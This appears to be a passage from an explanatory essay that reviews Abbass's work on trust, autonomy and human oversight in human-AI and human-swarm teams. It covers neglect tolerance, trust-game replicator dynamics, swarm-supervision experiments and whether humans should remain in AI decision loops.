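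However, IE in their paper stands for interaction effort, and less of it is better. They calculate the share of a person's time that a robot takes up as IE/(IE + NT). A robot that needs one minute of instruction for every nine minutes of neglect takes up 10% of a person's time, so that person could in theory run ten of them. Putting interaction effort into Abbass's formula would give higher scores to robots that are harder to instruct.

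Olsen and Goodrich give two warnings about neglect tolerance. A designer can increase it just by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to get into trouble. Users who don't trust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time that researchers record. This second effect is awkward for Abbass, because people's existing trust would influence a score meant to help decide how far to trust the machine.

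Neglect benevolence, a concept from research on robot swarms, is the idea that a swarm may do better if its operator waits before intervening. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined it formally in *Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms*. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. When messages took ten seconds to travel each way, operators gave about 18 commands on average instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected because it had more time to settle. But the operators found fewer targets, 16.7 instead of 19.9.

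Waiting can help a swarm hold together, but needing a long wait is hardly a sign of autonomy. Abbass's third formula can nevertheless give a higher score when functions take longer to settle. If every pair of the delivery robot's functions takes equally long to settle, the ratio for pairs is 64%, counting both orders of each pair and each function followed by itself. If the implemented pairs become twice as slow and the others stay the same, the ratio rises to 78%.

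The first formula avoids the problems of guesswork and direction, and a designer could use it before building anything. "Level of automation" would be a more accurate name for its result.

### Could an AI be an equal teammate?

The four outcomes assume that a person decides how much autonomy to give a machine. Abbass also considers machines with a more equal standing. Scholtz (2003) listed five roles for people who work with robots: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic and bystander. Abbass suggests that an advanced AI could fill any of them. For example, a robot might supervise a child learning multiplication, or regulate a patient's insulin as a mechanic would adjust a machine. But in 2019 he judged that an AI able to collaborate as an equal teammate was "technologically distant from today".

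He based this on a list by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They describe a "Basic Compact", the often unspoken agreement by which people on a team commit to shared goals and warn each other if they are dropping out. To be a team player, a machine would have to meet ten challenges:

1. Enter into a Basic Compact and help maintain the team's shared understanding.
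2. Model what its teammates intend and how they are getting on.
3. Be predictable, and predict others.
4. Accept direction when priorities change.
5. Make its own status and intentions obvious.
6. Interpret its teammates' signals.
7. Negotiate goals.
8. Plan collaboratively, treating plans as open to revision.
9. Help direct the team's attention to what matters.
10. Keep down the time and effort that coordination costs.

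Some of these requirements conflict. For instance, a machine that adapts to its operator may become less predictable. Other requirements are hard to meet with simple rules. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing, until it nears its limits and they have to take over unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say it tends to go off too early or too late in practice. They thought that agents might eventually be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be.

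Abbass pointed out that researchers were still struggling to infer people's intentions even in simple tasks with robots. He didn't think removing the people would solve the problem, because AIs would still have to negotiate goals, manage attention and limit the overhead of coordination. He predicted that even an AI more intelligent than a human would struggle to work in a team with other AIs, because negotiating and synchronising their actions would require so much computation.

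That prediction now looks wrong. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how a group of AI agents found an enzyme system of unknown function "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 950.

Bot Mutiny also reports that a Copenhagen biologist says his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. That casts doubt on whether the find was new, but hundreds of agents still worked on one project.

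The project doesn't show that AI has met all ten challenges. Agents can search different parts of a DNA database separately, and they have little reason to bargain over goals that scientists have set. Abbass thought teamwork was feasible in this kind of limited context. He also expected AI to outperform people at specific tasks in the near future, and protein design is now an example. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%.

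His forecast was weakest where it inferred poor teamwork from computational complexity. If negotiation is intractable, no efficient method can find the best agreement in every case. But human teams settle for an agreement that works instead of finding the best one, and AI agents can do the same.

Working with people remains a separate problem, and large teams of agents may make parts of it harder. If each of 950 agents wrote a report that took an hour to check, one scientist working 40 hours a week would need about 24 weeks to check them all. The agents would have to decide what deserved the scientist's attention, which is the ninth challenge. Agents that carry out a search under high-level direction are also closer to capable subordinates than to the equal partners Abbass had in mind.

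### Must people always be in some loop?

Abbass concludes that people will "always" take an active part in some of the decision loops that influence AI, however sophisticated it becomes. They may be in the loop, where a decision needs their input or approval, or on the loop, where they watch and can step in.

Abbass argues that AI has a role in society, that this role requires some relationship with people, and that people will therefore share in some decisions. The last step doesn't follow. Someone whose loan application an AI rejects has a relationship with it but no part in its decision. Abbass's risk table includes an arrangement where an AI performs all four components, and he describes the human there as "out of the loop". In another arrangement, the AI decides and holds the authority, and a human carries out the action without taking part in the decision.

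Abbass could reply that the table describes single tasks, but his conclusion is about society as a whole. He leaves the choice of destination to a human even in a self-driving car that handles sudden obstacles by itself. Similarly, a bank could leave every individual loan to an AI and still decide what kinds of loan the AI may offer and whether to keep using it.

A weaker claim does hold. As long as people keep the power to set an AI's purposes and to grant and withdraw its authority, they take part in some decisions that shape what it does. In Anthropic's biology project, for example, scientists gave the agents their direction, and Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists".

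But social integration doesn't guarantee that people will keep those powers. They could let another AI choose the goals, or depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would no longer be practical. If an AI only counts as socially integrated while people keep the powers, Abbass's conclusion is true by definition. It is then more useful as a requirement for designers and lawmakers than as a prediction. The requirement is fairly weak, since a loan officer who approves decisions without understanding them would meet it.

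## How have other researchers used and tested these ideas?

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) turn Abbass's prediction about human involvement into a requirement. They cite his 2019 paper for the principle that people must keep a leading position in shaping, implementing and running AI systems. The citation is brief, and the passage doesn't discuss his conditions for trust or his rules for dividing work. Liu and Xu base the degree of human involvement on risk. An AI could do routine work such as data entry on its own, would need supervision when moderating content, and would only support a human decision in surgery or the use of weapons. Abbass also considers how urgent a decision is and who has the skill to make it.

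Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 329 papers in *Trust in AI* and list Abbass's work among their references. Like him, they ask how to allocate functions between a human and a machine, who does the allocating, and who may authorise it. The resemblance is close, but this doesn't establish how much they took from him.

Their review does support his complaint that researchers have neglected machines' trust in people, which they say "has not been widely addressed in the literature". Their examples include an AI that must check whether the people supplying its data are reliable, and a medical system that must identify a user before sharing records. Both are much simpler than the Trust Bus, which would also estimate a person's intentions and emotions. A year later, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) raised the same gap in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, criticising an earlier survey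 for mainly covering trust in one direction.

### A trust game for many players

Abbass's trust game has the clearest research following of any part of his work. *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2016) extended the two-player trust game to a population of any size. Each player decides in advance to be a truster, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee. Every truster hands over the same sum, and the trustees share the total equally.

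A trustworthy trustee returns R1 times its share to the trusters and keeps the same amount, while an untrustworthy trustee keeps R2 times its share and returns nothing. R1 is above 1, and R2 lies between R1 and 2 × R1, so betrayal earns the trustee more but creates less total wealth.

The table shows an invented group of 20 players. Each truster hands over $10, and R1 = 6 and R2 = 8, as in one of the paper's examples.

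| Player | Number | What each one does | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 16 | Hands over $10 and receives $45 back | $35 |
| Trustworthy trustee | 3 | Receives $40, returns $240 and keeps $240 | $240 |
| Untrustworthy trustee | 1 | Receives $40, returns nothing and keeps $320 | $320 |

Together the players gain $1,600. They would gain the most, $2,090, with 19 trusters and a single trustworthy trustee.

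Abbass and colleagues used replicator equations, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average, to see where such a population would end up. An untrustworthy trustee always earns more than a trustworthy one (a third more in this example), so the untrustworthy share of trustees grows for as long as anybody trusts them. Trusters start losing money once fewer than one trustee in R1 is trustworthy, here one in six. This threshold is the same as R/(G + R) in the two-player game.

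Even a tiny number of untrustworthy players eventually eliminates the trusters. Some trustworthy trustees survive, but with nobody to trust them, everyone earns nothing and no player gains by copying another.

Trust lasts only if the population starts with no untrustworthy players. With R1 = 6, the population then settles at about 45% trusters and 55% trustworthy trustees. Given the payoffs, players would gain an average of $50 each at that point, although a very large population made up almost entirely of trusters could average nearly $110. Dishonesty is therefore not the only obstacle in this game, because being a trustee pays so well that too many players choose that role.

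### Does trust survive in later versions?

The original equations assume an infinite population. In *Finite population trust game replicators* (2016), Greenwood, Abbass and Petraki studied finite populations, where the number of each type must be a whole number. Rounding created some new resting points at which all three types survived, but these could disappear when the population size changed. The researchers treated them as artefacts and concluded that trusters would still die out if the population contained an untrustworthy player.

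Restricting who plays with whom made a bigger difference. In *A Networked N-Player Trust Game and Its Evolutionary Dynamics* (2018), Chica, Chiong and colleagues simulated players who interacted only with their neighbours in a network and adjusted their strategies according to their neighbours' payoffs. Trust could survive a substantial number of untrustworthy players. When betrayal was not very tempting, or almost nobody was untrustworthy at the start, trust was highest in dense networks where players had similar numbers of connections. In harder games, sparser networks with unequal numbers of connections did better.

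Lim and Masuda (2023), in *To trust or not to trust*, objected to two of the original assumptions, that trusters had to trust and that they could become trustees by imitating them. A saver who distrusts every bank can keep the money at home, and doesn't usually become a banker just because bankers are rich. The first objection is especially awkward for Abbass because his framework says that a truster must be free to decide, although his two-player game does let the truster keep the task.

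In Lim and Masuda's asymmetric version of the trust game, trusters can refuse to trust, and players learn only from others in the same role. Without another mechanism, the trusters survive but stop trusting. But rewarding trustees could be enough to promote trust at a reasonable cost. This fits the two-player game, where a smaller gain from betrayal makes honesty more likely.

Players may also alternate between trusting and being trusted, as the person and the machine do in Abbass's framework. Lim and Masuda (2024), in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, modelled this with a symmetric game, in which a player's success depends on its average payoff across both roles. Trust still failed to evolve in a well-mixed population, where any player can meet any other, whether each extra truster added more value than the one before, less, or the same amount.

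In Lim and Masuda's simulations with 1,024 players, trust and trustworthiness could evolve both on a grid, where everyone had four neighbours, and on networks with a few highly connected players. However, the same payoff rule could produce quite different outcomes on the two kinds of network. Lim and Masuda also found that the highly connected players influenced whether trust evolved, which suggests that an intervention might work best if it targeted them.

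These models all describe populations, and none of them tests trust between humans and machines. Their players copy whichever strategies do best, while a machine's behaviour depends on how its developers design and train it. A population of machines therefore needn't drift towards betrayal, though it might if betrayal were profitable and companies copied each other's most profitable designs. Because cognitive cyber symbiosis is itself a network, the models suggest that whether trust lasts in it may depend on who deals with whom as well as on how trustworthy each member is. Researchers could test this hypothesis with real teams.

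### Experiments with people and swarms

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass had 32 people supervise a simulated search by a swarm of drones. The swarm recommended whether to collect each possible target, and the person accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied the reliability of the recommendations and observed how people's trust and behaviour changed.

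The experimenters found that trust mediated the effect of a swarm's reliability on people's reliance on it. People trusted a more reliable swarm more, and this helped explain why they accepted more of its recommendations. However, the experimenters controlled reliability and not trust, so something else that grows along with trust, such as habit, could produce a similar pattern. The analysis also needed a measure of trust separate from reliance, which fits Lee and See's definition better than Abbass's.

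With higher reliability, people correctly accepted more good recommendations but correctly rejected fewer bad ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and its operator catches 24 of the errors, so six get through. If a more reliable swarm makes only ten errors but its operator has relaxed and catches four, six still get through. The person kept the final say in the experiment, so withholding authority from a machine doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking it effectively.

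In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass gave 32 participants swarm tasks under different levels of reliability and transparency. Trust based on either quality was associated with greater reliance and faster responses. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, and trust based on transparency with more, so transparency may help people decide when not to rely on the swarm.

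These are correlations in a small sample, but they support the warning in Abbass's 2019 risk table about people who authorise an opaque AI's decisions. The experiment suggests that this danger could grow as the machine becomes more reliable, because people then have a reason to stop checking it. Hussein and colleagues conclude that people need transparency to take part in the decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable.

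*Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, by Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues including Hussein and Abbass, divides transparency into interpretability, explainability and predictability. An e-cookie could do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might explain every handover clearly afterwards but still surprise the pilot each time.

Other researchers have tested swarms that share control with a person. *Trust of humans in supervisory control of swarm robots* (2018) compares manual control, full autonomy and a mixed arrangement that switches control between the human and the swarm when performance declines. The mixed arrangement is a working example of what Abbass calls a measurement-based allocation logic. It responds only to performance, whereas an e-cookie would also respond to signs that the human or the machine had become untrustworthy.

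*Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* reports a related set of user studies in which people tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance, which they couldn't perceive clearly. An operator might therefore trust a swarm because it flies in a tidy formation, even while it misses targets. If a system that allocates work by trust treated the operator's trust as evidence of the swarm's performance, it could give more work to a swarm that only looked competent.

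### Similar ideas from elsewhere

Baber and colleagues' "ladder of trust" comes closer to allocating functions by trust. They don't cite Abbass, and they take their account of trust from Lewis and Marsh, but like him they think allocation should change during a mission, with trust rising or falling as the team performs. Their maze simulation, which had no human participants, can be used to check whether such a rule produces sensible allocations. However, the programmer defines the simulated agents' trust, whereas an e-cookie would have to infer a real person's state from noisy signals.

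Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), a group from several American space organisations, arrived at something like Abbass's comparison of automation with autonomy. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* proposes rating autonomous systems on two nine-level scales, one for technical readiness and one for trust. A system reaches trust level 1 when its designer finds the concept acceptable, level 5 when an operator accepts and understands its performance in a simulated environment, and level 9 when the whole community of operators accepts and understands its performance across many conditions, including some known to cause errors.

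Hobbs and colleagues rate trust separately from readiness. High trust with low readiness means over-confidence, and low trust with high readiness means under-confidence. Their scales can therefore show when a machine deserves trust but doesn't get it, which Abbass's four outcomes cannot. They don't cite Abbass, but they adopt a 2017 definition by Lacher that judges a system's competence against the authority it has, so Abbass was not alone in linking the two.

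Hobbs and colleagues also give a real example of people extending a machine's authority in stages. The operators of AEGIS, software that chooses targets for Mars rovers to examine, let it do more and more of the planning before they allowed it to act on its choices. NASA first sent it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, after the rover had spent almost six years on Mars, and the Curiosity rover has used it routinely since May 2016. This is close to what Abbass's 2019 conditions recommend, but the authority grew slowly and people decided each step. An e-cookie would have to make comparable judgements during a mission, sometimes within seconds.

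### Do human-AI teams outperform AI alone?

Even a well-calibrated team improves performance only if it does better than its members would separately. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) reviews evidence from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Tong reports that human-AI teams tend to do worse than AI alone at judgement and decision tasks, but that people and AI gain from working together on creating content and formulating problems.

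Adding a person can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right and a person reviews them all. If the person corrects five of the ten errors but overturns eight right answers, the team gets 87 right. The person helps only by correcting more wrong answers than the right ones they overturn. This gets harder as the AI improves, because an AI that gets 98 cases right leaves only two errors to correct. Tong attributes the failures partly to people's tendency to reject good advice or follow bad advice, and partly to the gradual loss of their own skills.

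This is a problem for any system that requires human approval of every decision to improve accuracy. It is less of a problem for the e-cookie, at least in principle, because it could leave most cases to the AI and send the person only those where the person was likely to do better. To do so, it would have to recognise when the AI was probably wrong, and the average result for human-AI teams doesn't show whether software could do that.

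Abbass wants people involved for accuracy, but also because he worries about who is accountable when an AI holds all the authority. A bank, for example, might accept three more mistakes in every 100 loans so that a named officer answers for each loan.

Most of the experiments on such teams also took place in laboratories. Chen and colleagues note this limitation in O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents. Laboratory teams may not have time to build the long relationships that cognitive cyber symbiosis depends on, so their results could understate what an established team can do. The experiments could also be too short to show the deskilling that Tong describes.

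Tong also describes a more basic disagreement about whether AI should be a teammate. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which the computer would be like a colleague, and Abbass's framework has the same aim. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, rejects the teammate metaphor and wants "supertools" that combine high levels of automation and human control. A digital camera, for instance, adjusts to the light and steadies the image, but the photographer still controls the picture.

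An e-cookie might take over work from its user if it doubts the user's identity, but a supertool would not, which makes responsibility clearer and the machine's behaviour easier to predict. However, a photographer has time to look at a picture and take another, while a pilot with five seconds' warning of a storm has no time to try again. Shneiderman's approach is therefore most persuasive where people can see and correct the results, while Abbass's questions about authority matter most where they can't.
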